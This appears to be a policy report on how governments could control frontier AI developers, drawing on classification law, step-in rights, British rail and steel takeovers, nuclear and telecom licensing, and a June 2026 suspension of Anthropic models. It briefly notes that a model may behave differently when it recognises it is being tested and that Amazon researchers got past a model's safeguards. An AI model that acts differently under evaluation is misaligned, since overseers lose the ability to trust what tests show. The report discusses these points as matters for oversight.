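One objection is that these limits come from a narrow definition of protected work. If the government classified the weights of every dangerous model, uncleared staff could not handle them and the developer could not publish them.

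The current definition of classified information leaves little room to classify privately developed models. Under the eCFR rules, officials can classify information that a contractor developed on its own only if it both incorporates secrets the contractor had already received and is owned, commissioned or controlled by the government. A model that a developer retrained on intelligence reports for a federal agency could qualify, but one it trained on ordinary text and code for the public would not. The president could change the executive order behind the definition, but the secrecy rules mostly bind officials and companies that have agreed to them.

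Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons can be secret even if a private person worked it out without government help. Congress could pass a similar law for AI models above a certain level of capability. The courts have never fully settled how far such a law may restrict speech. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

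Export controls could bring model weights under foreign-ownership agreements without a new definition of classified information. Under the Department of Defense manual, security committees at foreign-owned contractors must protect export-controlled information as well as classified information. If a cleared developer had such a committee and the Commerce Department controlled exports of its weights, government-approved directors would help decide which foreigners could receive them. Developers without a foreign-ownership agreement would not be covered.

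Classifying the weights could easily restrict more than the government intended. Personal clearances normally go only to US citizens, and many AI researchers are foreign nationals. The June order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two new models, and the company took the models offline for everyone. Outside evaluators such as METR would need clearances to examine classified weights, and would probably have to keep more of their findings secret.

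The objection is therefore right that a new law could turn secrecy rules into a power to stop releases. An official would still have to decide whether a developer could safely offer a classified model to the public. DCSA's inspectors know how to check safes, networks and staff records, but they would need different tests and experts to judge whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers.

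## Step-in rights and operators of last resort

A step-in right lets a government, or a company it appoints, temporarily run a project when the operator fails or endangers the public. Revoking a clearance or ending a contract, by contrast, removes an operator without supplying a replacement. Governments usually obtain step-in rights through long contracts for roads, prisons and hospitals that private companies build and operate. A few laws create similar powers without a contract.

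### How stepping in differs from other takeovers

After a step-in, the operator normally returns, and it keeps its contract and property. The other common remedies either go further or serve a party other than the government.

| Remedy | Who takes charge | What happens to the contract or company |
|---|---|---|
| Step-in | The public authority or its appointee, often for hours or weeks | The contract continues and the operator resumes work |
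| Lenders' step-in | The project's banks or a company they choose | The contract continues, so that the project can repay its loans |
| Termination | The authority or a new contractor | The contract ends, and the authority may owe a final payment |
| Special administration | An administrator whom a court appoints | The insolvent company keeps serving the public until a rescue or sale |
| Nationalisation | The state | The state becomes the owner and normally owes compensation |

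Britain put Bulb, an energy supplier with about 1.5 million customers, into special administration in November 2021. The administrator kept supplying its customers until a competitor, Octopus, took over the business in December 2022.

### A standard step-in clause

The World Bank's *Guidance on PPP Contractual Provisions* (2019) includes a model clause for public-private partnerships. Suppose the federal lease in the imagined venture contained that clause, and the builder's cooling system began to fail.

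The agency could step in if it reasonably believed it had to act because of an emergency, a legal duty, or a serious risk to people, property or the environment. Overheating that might start a fire would qualify. Releasing a dangerous model might not qualify, because the clause covers action "in connection with the Service", and the builder's service is to supply working machines.

Before stepping in, the agency should tell the builder in writing what it will do, why, when and for how long. In an emergency, it can act first and send the notice as soon as practicable. If the builder has broken the contract, the agency should normally give it a chance to fix the problem first.

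The agency can take over the whole project or only the affected part. The builder must provide access and staff and must not obstruct the work. The World Bank also advises getting subcontractors to accept the step-in right, since the company that maintains the cooling system would otherwise have no duty to work for the agency.

Who pays depends on who caused the problem. If the builder did, the agency can recover its costs, usually by deducting them from what it owes the builder. Otherwise the agency bears its own costs and compensates the builder. In the imagined venture, the developer, not the government, pays the builder, so the agency would have nothing to deduct from. Some French contracts solve this by requiring a bank guarantee.

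In Australia and some EU countries, an authority that steps in after a breach may accept liability only for fraud, bad faith or gross negligence in an emergency. Under such terms, an agency could damage expensive chips in a data centre through ordinary carelessness and owe nothing. According to the World Bank, lenders may accept a step-in right only where the authority has experience running the kind of service involved.

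The agency hands the project back by giving at least five business days' notice, and the builder then resumes its duties. The agency never has to step in, and if it does, it doesn't have to fix the problem.

The World Bank warns that step-in rights may not suit an authority that lacks operating expertise and cannot hire qualified contractors. An authority could find many firms to run a data centre's cooling but very few to run a frontier model.

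### Britain's railways

An operator of last resort is a body that takes over an essential service when no private company will or should run it. Under the Railways Act 1993, the British government had to keep passenger trains running if a private operator's contract ended without a replacement. It kept a state-owned company ready to take over.

| Route | Takeover | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
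| East Coast | November 2009 | National Express would not keep funding its losses | Paid the government about £1 billion, then returned to a private operator in 2015 |
| East Coast | June 2018 | Stagecoach and Virgin had promised more than the route earned | Stayed public |
| Northern | March 2020 | Poor punctuality and finances | Stayed public, and still lacked enough Sunday crews in 2024 |
| Southeastern | October 2021 | The operator had not declared more than £25 million it owed the government | Stayed public |
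| TransPennine Express | May 2023 | Months of cancellations | Stayed public, with fewer cancellations but for a time a thinner timetable |

The government took over TransPennine Express 17 days after announcing the decision. It could move quickly because train operators own very little. A public body owns the tracks, leasing companies own most of the trains, and staff transferred automatically to the new operator under employment law, so the same crews could run the same trains the next morning. Staff also keep their old working agreements in these transfers, which is partly why Northern's Sunday service remained poor after its own takeover.

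An AI developer that rents its data centres also owns few of the machines it uses, but it owns its model weights, and no American law would transfer its engineers to a successor.

### British Steel

In March 2025 British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, began consulting its workers on closing Britain's last two working blast furnaces, at Scunthorpe. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026) reports that the government had no budget or legal power to intervene. On March 28 officials advised ministers to let the company decide, having found "no affordable solution". On March 31 they learned that, because orders had been cancelled and diverted, raw materials would fall to their minimum level within days, and a furnace that cools is costly and difficult to restart.

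The UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025), an emergency law passed in one day on April 12, lets a minister order a steelmaker to keep specified assets in use. If the company disobeys, or the minister sees a risk that it will, officials may enter the premises by force and do anything the company could do to keep the assets running. People on the premises must help. Disobeying a direction can bring up to two years in prison, and the government can recover its costs from the company.

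Officials and their advisers reached the site that evening. The intervention shut Jingye's representatives out of the premises and the company's accounts, and British Steel named an interim chief executive two days later. On April 25 the plant was one day away from its minimum stock of iron ore pellets, but a ship brought more on April 30 and the furnaces stayed lit.

Running the plant was harder than entering it. The National Audit Office reports that the company had 203 critical jobs to fill and that production fell behind plan almost every week. By the end of January 2026 the government had spent £377 million, of which £359 million went to British Steel, about £1.2 million a day.

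The auditors also found that the government had intervened without a clear exit strategy. The Department for Business and Trade had told Parliament that it would end its directions once it found a solution for the company, preferably with private investment. But no buyer came forward, according to The Irish Times' *Britain nationalises British Steel in bid to safeguard domestic steelmaking* (2026), and the state took ownership on July 16, 2026. The business secretary estimated that the intervention had cost about £640 million by then, InDaily's *UK nationalises British Steel in ‘public interest’* (2026) reports. Jingye has begun consultations under an investment treaty and calls the compensation on offer "virtually zero", according to Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026).

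The UK's Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 allows directions only to secure the "continued and safe use" of assets. A minister could probably order a pause to repair an unsafe furnace, but not a permanent closure. A similar law for AI developers would greatly help the government keep operations running when an operator wanted to leave, but it would give officials little power to stop a model's release.

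### Owners and factories abroad

The trains and furnaces in the British cases were all in Britain. Germany had a harder task in 2022 with Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of Russia's state gas company, Gazprom. The subsidiary supplied German utilities and owned the country's largest gas storage facility. About five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom said it was giving up the subsidiary, and a little-known new owner ordered its liquidation.

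On April 4 the economy ministry made Germany's energy network regulator the company's trustee. The regulator took over the shareholders' votes and could dismiss managers, while the staff kept trading gas. In May Russia imposed sanctions on the company and cut off its supplies. The trusteeship gave Germany no control over that gas, so the company had to buy replacements at very high prices. A state bank eventually provided a credit line of up to €13.8 billion, and Germany nationalised the company in November. Its customers kept their gas, but the temporary takeover ended in state ownership, as at British Steel.

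The Dutch government tried a lighter measure on Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, it invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law it had never used before, according to DutchNews.nl's *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025). The government said in *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) that it was concerned Europe could lose crucial technology and production. The order was closer to a veto than to a takeover, because the minister could block or reverse harmful company decisions while ordinary production continued. It could last at most a year, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*.

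An Amsterdam court separately suspended Nexperia's chief executive and placed the company's shares under management. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) stresses that members of Nexperia's board started that case.

China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory (Taylor Wessing, 2025), which had supplied about 70 percent of the company's shipments (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). Carmakers ran low on chips, and Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico (Lincoln Daily News, *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*, 2025). The minister suspended the order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it.

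The court's measures outlasted the minister's order but have not reunited the company. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials regard the Chinese subsidiaries as effectively separate and under Wingtech's control. On November 11, 2026, the court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million if it does. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

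An AI developer whose foreign office holds a copy of its weights could split as Nexperia did, and probably faster. Nexperia's Chinese arm had to find new suppliers of silicon wafers, while the AI developer's foreign office would need only chips and electricity.

### Emergency powers in the United States

Several American laws let the government take over particular kinds of private facility without the owner's consent. Under section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, if Congress declares a war or national emergency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may suspend reactor licences, recover nuclear material, and enter and operate a plant. Even without such a declaration, section 188 lets the commission take possession of a plant whose licence it has revoked if the public still needs the plant's electricity. The commission can then have the plant run until someone else obtains a licence. Both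 sections entitle the owner to compensation. The commission does not appear to have used either one to run a commercial reactor.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take over or close facilities for wire communication in war or under threat of war. The president may do the same to radio stations in those circumstances and in other national emergencies. Three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, President Roosevelt used section 706 to let a wartime board take control of radio stations or close them.

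The government could argue that a data centre answering users over fibre-optic cables is a facility for wire communication. A developer would reply that it sells computation and that someone else carries the messages. In 2010, during a debate over a supposed "internet kill switch", supporters of a cybersecurity bill cited section 706 as evidence that presidents already had broad shutdown powers. No court has decided how far section 706 applies to the internet, let alone AI.

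A president who acted without such a law would face the precedent set by *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize the mills.

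Courts now rely mostly on Justice Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's will. A developer would argue that its seizure falls in the weakest category, because Congress let the power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act expire in 1953. The government would answer that the case falls in the uncertain category, because Congress has never considered the seizure of an AI developer.

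The ruling does not guarantee quick protection. Truman held the mills for most of eight weeks before he lost in court, and the hypothetical developer plans to release its model in ten days.

### What it would take to run a frontier developer

Officials who lawfully entered a frontier developer's offices would still need its staff and passwords. Developers encrypt their weights and limit who can reach them. Anthropic, for example, said in 2025 that access to its weights required approval from two people. A new operator would need the encryption keys, the software that spreads a model across many chips, and the accounts that control servers, web addresses and payments. A hostile administrator could delete credentials in seconds, so a government could have far less time to act than at Scunthorpe, where stocks took weeks to run down.

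The new operator would also need computing power. Cloud contracts commonly limit a customer's ability to transfer its rights and let the cloud company suspend service for nonpayment, so a government that stepped in would have to pay the bills from the first day.

Staff may be the hardest part of an AI company to keep after a government steps in. British Steel's permanent workforce grew from 3,683 to 4,052 in the nine months after the intervention, but its steelworkers wanted the plant to stay open and had no other British blast furnaces to go to. AI engineers can find work at a competitor within days, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave over the change of chief executive in 2023. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, so the US government could not make them stay, though it could offer them more money.

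No US agency is known to have run a frontier model for millions of customers. National laboratories operate some of the world's largest supercomputers, but they do not monitor a commercial service around the clock for misuse or repair its safeguards. A cloud company is the most plausible operator of last resort. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already offer other developers' models on their platforms, so they have much of the necessary software and experience.

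A cloud company could perhaps keep a model running unchanged for several weeks. After that, the model might become more dangerous, because users would keep finding ways around its safeguards and the people who knew how to repair them would have left. The agency would also have to pay for a service that might never become profitable.

### An insolvent operator

Suppose the builder in the imagined venture runs out of money while hospitals are using an older model that the developer runs in the builder's data centre. If the lease contains a step-in clause, the landlord agency can hire another data centre company to maintain power and cooling. The developer keeps running the model, so the agency needs no knowledge of AI.

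The agency would need to step in before the builder filed for bankruptcy, because afterwards it would generally need the court's permission. US bankruptcy law has special rules for railways that require the court to consider the public interest as well as creditors' interests, but no such rules for data centres. Congress could extend the railway rules to data centres, or the agency could negotiate a plan with the builder's main lenders before any crisis.

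Stepping in is much harder if the developer itself becomes insolvent. The lease gives the agency no rights against the developer, and the weights would be among the developer's most valuable assets. Creditors might want to sell them to the highest bidder, who might have weaker safeguards. A bankruptcy trustee could keep the service going during the sale, but only if someone lent enough money for wages and computing. The government could make that loan and require safe operation and notice to hospitals as conditions.

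### An operator that refuses to shut down

Suppose the developer has money and staff but has released its dangerous model through its own servers. Criminals are using it to attack banks. An agency with legal authority orders the developer to shut the model down, and the developer refuses.

A landlord with a well-drafted step-in clause could enter a data centre and cut the power, which would stop a dangerous model at that site within minutes. But hospitals using an older model hosted there would lose it too, and the developer could restart the dangerous model elsewhere. A government needs one working copy and skilled people to keep a service running. Halting a model takes much less skill, but the government must reach every copy.

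An order to the cloud companies would therefore be more useful than control of one building. They could disable the developer's access at all their sites while leaving other customers' machines running. The order would not reach servers the developer owned or rented secretly abroad, or copies of weights it had already published.

| What to prepare | To keep a service running | To halt a model |
|---|---|---|
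| Copies | One current copy in safe storage, with its keys and software | A list of every site that holds or runs the weights |
| People | A standby operator, and bonuses for key engineers who stay | A contact at each site who can cut access at any hour |
| Contracts | Cloud companies agree to serve the standby operator | Cloud companies agree to stop the model on an authorised order |
| Law | Power to direct the operator or replace it | Express power to order a shutdown, with quick court review |
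| Money | Funds for wages, electricity and computing | Help for customers who lose the service |

A takeover power could also help with SEE, because officials in control of the company could read its test results. On CHANGE, they could order a stricter safeguard but would need the remaining engineers to build it. On STOP, stepping in before the planned release would work only if the law allowed officials to take over to prevent harm and they secured the weights before anyone could publish them.

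The standby operator could run the regular tests of whether the stored copy still works. The agency could also rehearse a shutdown once a year. Every site would cut off a harmless test model while the agency timed the process, and hospitals would switch to their backup systems.

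## Operating licences in nuclear power and telecommunications

An operating licence controls a company for as long as it operates, whereas a step-in right applies only once the operator fails. A licence requirement also reverses the legal default. A company may carry out an activity that its lease or charter doesn't mention, but if the law requires a licence, the activity is illegal without one, even if every investor, landlord and customer wants it.

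A company cannot operate without a licence, whereas it can avoid the conditions of a public loan by declining the loan. The regulator's control continues after approval, and because that control is based on law, the regulator doesn't have to bargain with each company.

### How a reactor licence works

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a commercial reactor in the United States. Each licence includes technical specifications, which list the plant's operating limits, the tests its staff must carry out, and what they must do if the plant goes outside those limits. If staff at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, found that the reactor was leaking, they had to begin shutting it down within six hours and reach a cold shutdown within 30 hours, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. No official has to order such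 a shutdown, because the plant would break its licence by continuing to run.

Federal rules also require plant owners to report events at their plants to the NRC. Owners have one hour to report a declared emergency, four or eight hours for many less serious events, and usually 60 days to submit a written report on significant ones. The information must be complete and accurate, so a company that misleads the NRC commits a separate violation.

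The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at plants since 1978. According to the NRC, each plant has at least two, who read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and listen to employees' safety concerns. NRC rules require plants to give them unfettered access. To keep inspectors from growing too close to plant employees, the agency discourages them from socialising together and moves inspectors after at most seven years.

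Owners can make small changes to a nuclear plant without the regulator's approval, but they need a licence amendment if a change would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would let owners use estimates of accident risk to show that a change falls below this threshold, so they could make more changes without approval.

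The NRC's sanctions range from a demand for repairs to closure. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the agency may take no formal action over a minor problem, but for a serious one it can fine the owner or issue an order that modifies, suspends or revokes the licence. If safety requires it, an order takes effect at once. The owner can then demand a hearing and later go to court.

### Peach Bottom, 1987

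On March 24, 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a tip that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, to shut down one reactor within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The plant's other working reactor was already shut for refuelling.

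The NRC issued the order because, as it restated in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), it "no longer had reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. The agency did not have to prove that an accident was likely. The company had to restore the agency's assurance before it could restart the plant.

This took two years. In August 1988 the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million, its largest until then. It also fined 33 current or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each, the first time it had penalised individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The commissioners voted 3–0 in April 1989 to let the plant restart. The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric far more than the fine. The company later paid the plant's co-owners about $131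 million to settle their claims over the shutdown.

The order followed a tip, even though the NRC had inspectors at the plant. NRC investigators also heard a secondhand allegation that an operator had twice woken a sleeping NRC inspector. The allegation came from Philadelphia Electric, which had an interest in spreading the blame.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

The NRC was much less decisive at Davis-Besse. In 2001, inspections at a similar plant found dangerous cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect the tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the plant at the end of March 2002.

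The NRC drafted an order to close the plant by the end of December, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. On March 7, with the plant shut, FirstEnergy found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a thin inner lining, which had begun to bulge and crack, still held back the water. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

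GAO found that the NRC's resident inspectors had seen deposits of the acid but had not recognised what they might mean. The NRC also rated FirstEnergy a "good performer", so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. It had no written guidance for deciding when to close a plant, so it used its guidance on licence amendments. GAO's consultants said the NRC's estimate of the accident risk was too low. Even that estimate exceeded the level the NRC generally accepts.

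The NRC replied that the draft report was unbalanced, and argued that a regulator must rely heavily on its licensees for accurate information (NRC, 2004). This defence has some merit, because FirstEnergy admitted in 2006 that employees had misled the NRC about the reactor's condition. The company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC had already fined it $5.45 million, and it had spent about $600 million on repairs and replacement electricity.

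False information only partly explains the delay. The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had acted largely to limit FirstEnergy's costs, and that its staff had in effect required absolute proof of a safety problem. At Peach Bottom, the NRC had needed only a loss of confidence to act. The law gave the NRC the same power in both cases, but at Davis-Besse its staff took on a burden of proof that the law had placed on the company.

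After Davis-Besse shut down, the NRC did not let it restart for two years. A regulator that hesitates to close a running plant may find it easier to keep a stopped one shut, because the owner then has to make the case for restarting. GAO counted only one order closing an operating plant in the NRC's first 28 years, at Peach Bottom, although owners have also shut plants down under less formal pressure.

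### New demands on old plants

The backfit rule limits what the NRC can demand of an existing plant, which gives owners who have spent billions of dollars on a reactor some protection against changing requirements. eCFR's *§ 50.109 Backfitting* defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new requirement or a new interpretation of an old one. The NRC may normally impose a backfit only if it finds, through a documented analysis, that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the cost.

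The rule has three exceptions:

1. The plant needs the change to comply with its licence, existing rules or its owner's written commitments.
2. The plant needs the change to provide adequate protection for public health and safety.
3. The NRC is defining or redefining what counts as adequate protection.

In these cases the NRC must document its reasons but does not have to weigh costs against benefits. If the danger is immediate, it can act first and write the evaluation afterwards. This separation of safety from cost came partly from a 1987 decision in which a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it could have let the NRC consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required.

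Whether a safety change goes ahead can depend on whether it must pass a cost test. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American plants to prepare backup equipment such as portable pumps. It treated this as necessary for adequate protection, so the cost test did not apply. A proposal to put filters on the emergency vents of some reactors did have to pass the test, and the NRC dropped it in 2015 after analysis found that the filters would add too little safety.

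The backfit rule may soon change. The NRC's September proposals include an update to how it sets new requirements for existing plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

The rule would suit AI less well than reactors because a developer can often change a model's safeguards in days, while rebuilding part of a reactor can take years. A regulator that had to prove a substantial benefit before each new demand would fall behind users looking for ways around the safeguards.

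### Chinese carriers and section 214

Section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934 requires telephone companies and similar carriers to have authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC gives most carriers domestic authority automatically, but a carrier that wants to connect the United States with other countries must apply. Section 214 also generally requires a carrier to get the FCC's permission before it discontinues a service.

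The FCC relies on other agencies for much of its national security expertise. It sends applications from companies with significant foreign ownership to Team Telecom, a group of officials from the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments. President Trump formalized the group in April 2020, giving it 120 days for a first review and 90 more for difficult cases.

Team Telecom can recommend that the FCC approve an application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. For a conditional approval, it negotiates a mitigation agreement in which the company might promise to store customer records in the United States, report security breaches and accept inspections. The FCC then makes compliance a condition of the licence, so a company that breaks its agreement with the Justice Department can lose its right to operate.

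This happened to China Telecom's American subsidiary, which had held its authorisation for nearly 20 years. In April 2020 Team Telecom recommended that the FCC revoke it. The group found that 13 of the 14 factors it considered favoured revocation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2020), and it ruled out further mitigation partly because the company had responded slowly to its requests. The FCC opened proceedings in December 2020. On October 26, 2021, it revoked the authorisation and gave the company 60 days to end its services (JURIST's *FCC revokes China Telecom’s authority to operate in the US* (2021)).

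The FCC based its decision on China Telecom's conduct as well as its ownership. Industrial Cyber's *China Telecom cannot operate in the US* reports that the FCC found the company had wilfully broken two of the five promises it made to the government in a 2007 mitigation agreement. Without that agreement, the FCC would have had to rely more on what China Telecom might do.

The FCC also revoked the authorisations of China Unicom and two smaller carriers in early 2022. Federal appeals courts upheld the decisions against China Telecom in 2022 and China Unicom in 2024. China Unicom had argued that the Communications Act does not expressly give the FCC the power to revoke this kind of authorisation. Congress could avoid that dispute by expressly stating the power in a new licensing law.

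Revocation was slow, with about 20 months between Team Telecom's recommendation and the deadline for China Telecom to end its services. It disrupted the public relatively little because customers could switch to another carrier. The FCC prepared a guide for them, including a version in Chinese, according to Next TV's *FCC Pulls Plug on China Telecom Americas*. The decision covered only services that require authorisation under section 214, so China Telecom could continue some of its cloud and internet business in the United States.

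### Britain's Huawei directions

Since 2003, most telecoms companies in Britain have been able to run a network without an individual licence, provided they follow general conditions that the regulator, Ofcom, enforces. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 added security duties, with fines of up to 10 percent of a company's turnover. It also lets a minister designate a supplier as a security risk and direct telecoms companies to limit or stop their use of that supplier's equipment. Together, these rules give the government much of the control that a licence provides.

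Britain inspected equipment from the Chinese company Huawei for years, but no agreed standard required the government to act on the inspectors' warnings. From 2010, engineers with security clearances examined Huawei's products at a centre in Banbury that the company paid for and British officials oversaw. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and could give only limited assurance about the risks. The government did not ban Huawei from 5G mobile networks until July 2020, after American export controls forced the company to change its chip suppliers and British experts concluded that they could no longer vouch for its future products.

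The ban became legally binding in October 2022, when the government issued directions to 35 telecoms companies. They had to immediately stop installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks. They also had to remove Huawei equipment from sites important to national security by January 28, 2023, and from the core of their networks by December 31, 2023. They have until the end of 2027 to remove it from their 5G networks altogether. In 2020 ministers estimated that the ban would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

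The original deadline for the network core was January 2023, but the government extended it after operators asked for more time to avoid outages. BT, which runs one of the country's largest networks, still missed the later deadline for some of its older mobile services, and the government does not appear to have fined it. BT's millions of users could not switch networks as easily as China Telecom's American customers could.

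### What made the licences effective

The legal default against operating a reactor helped the NRC most when officials were willing to act on doubts about safety, as they were at Peach Bottom. The same default applied at Davis-Besse, but it had little effect once the staff began looking for proof that the plant was unsafe.

Inspectors need expertise as well as access. Those at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant could go almost anywhere in it but did not know that the deposits they saw could mean severe corrosion. The FCC, by contrast, has no inspectors stationed at the networks it licenses, and got its technical and intelligence advice from Team Telecom. This arrangement worked for judging a foreign owner, but might work less well for noticing an unreported fault.

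The NRC's commissioners voted on March 25, 2026 for changes that, together with other efficiencies, cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Each site previously received about 2,000 hours a year, so about 1,240 would remain. Every plant keeps its two resident inspectors. However, the NRC will stop leading security drills by 2028 and will observe drills led by the plants instead (Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026)).

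The NRC justifies the cuts by citing the industry's safety record, which has improved. But it also inspected Davis-Besse less because it thought the owner was performing well, and it may now have fewer experts to catch a similar mistake. GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that the agency had lost about 500 staff, net of hiring, between July 2024 and June 2026. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur questioned whether the NRC had studied the combined effect of revising 47 regulations at once.

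Measurable standards work best when the consequences of missing them are decided in advance. A technical specification sets a deadline for shutting down a plant if a reading is outside its limit, which leaves a reluctant official little room to bargain. The NRC also had a numerical guideline for acceptable risk at Davis-Besse, but its staff could weigh the guideline against other factors, and they let the plant run even though its risk was above that level.

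A regulator also needs sanctions between a warning and closure. Mitigation agreements let the FCC tighten a carrier's conditions before ending its business. Court review makes these powers more acceptable to companies and investors. It doesn't have to delay an emergency order if the company must obey first and challenge the order afterwards, as is usual in nuclear power.

Regulators' reluctance to shut down a plant or network is harder to remedy. It partly reflects the public's dependence on a service, as with BT's network. But FirstEnergy could buy replacement electricity while Davis-Besse was shut, and the NRC still hesitated because of the cost to the company. Moving inspectors every seven years guards against personal friendships, but not against a senior official's concern for a company's finances. Political pressure can also weaken a regulator. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026)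 warns that the current reforms must not damage public confidence in the NRC's independence. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause.

### What an AI model lacks

A frontier model lacks several of the features that make a reactor easier to license.

| | Nuclear reactor | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A fixed site that needs nuclear fuel, which is itself under licence | Weights that can move to another data centre within hours |
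| Measure of safety | Limits on temperature and pressure, and estimates of the yearly chance of core damage | Tests of dangerous abilities, but no agreed score that counts as safe |
| Rate of change | A design that lasts for decades | New versions within months and frequent smaller updates |
| Experience | Decades of records from many similar plants | A few months with each version |
| Inspectors | Residents with a legal right of access | Evaluators whom the developer has invited |

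A model may also behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it, which a pressure gauge cannot do.

Regulators can work around some of these gaps. A regulator can license the developer instead of the building, so that the licence covers the model wherever it runs. It can also set a useful rule without a complete measure of safety. For example, a technical specification could require the developer to withdraw a model within six hours of learning that users can reliably bypass its protections against use in cyberattacks. Officials would still have to define "reliably", but they would not have to decide how safe the model was overall.

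If the developer in the imagined venture held such a licence, it would have to report its hacking tests within hours, and a resident inspector could examine the results and ask for more tests. This would serve SEE much better than waiting for a board paper. The planned release would count as a major change and need an amendment, so the regulator could serve STOP just by withholding approval, although the developer could still break the law and publish the weights.

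CHANGE would depend on the agency's staff. They could order a stronger safeguard, but they might misjudge a poor one, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse misjudged the acid deposits. For RUN, the regulator could borrow from both industries. Like section 214, the licence could forbid the developer to withdraw, without permission, a model that hospitals use. Nuclear plant owners must set aside money to dismantle their reactors, and the regulator could similarly require a developer to set aside enough for several months of wages and computing costs. If the developer went bankrupt, this protected fund could keep the older model running while hospitals moved to another.

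## Government approval of AI model releases

No American law requires developers to get a licence before releasing an AI model. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market in one evening, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its next model to about 20 customers at the White House's request. Officials relied on export law, which exists mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and on a formally voluntary review scheme.

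### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can let officials examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government.

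The developer can also decline the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could be missed if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. The test also measures only hacking ability, so a model dangerous for another reason, such as helping to make a pathogen, would not qualify for review.

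The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. This falls short of a ban on licensing, because another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. An agency could still restrict a model under an older law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

### June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend important software. US officials helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

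On the evening of June 11, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told the administration that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

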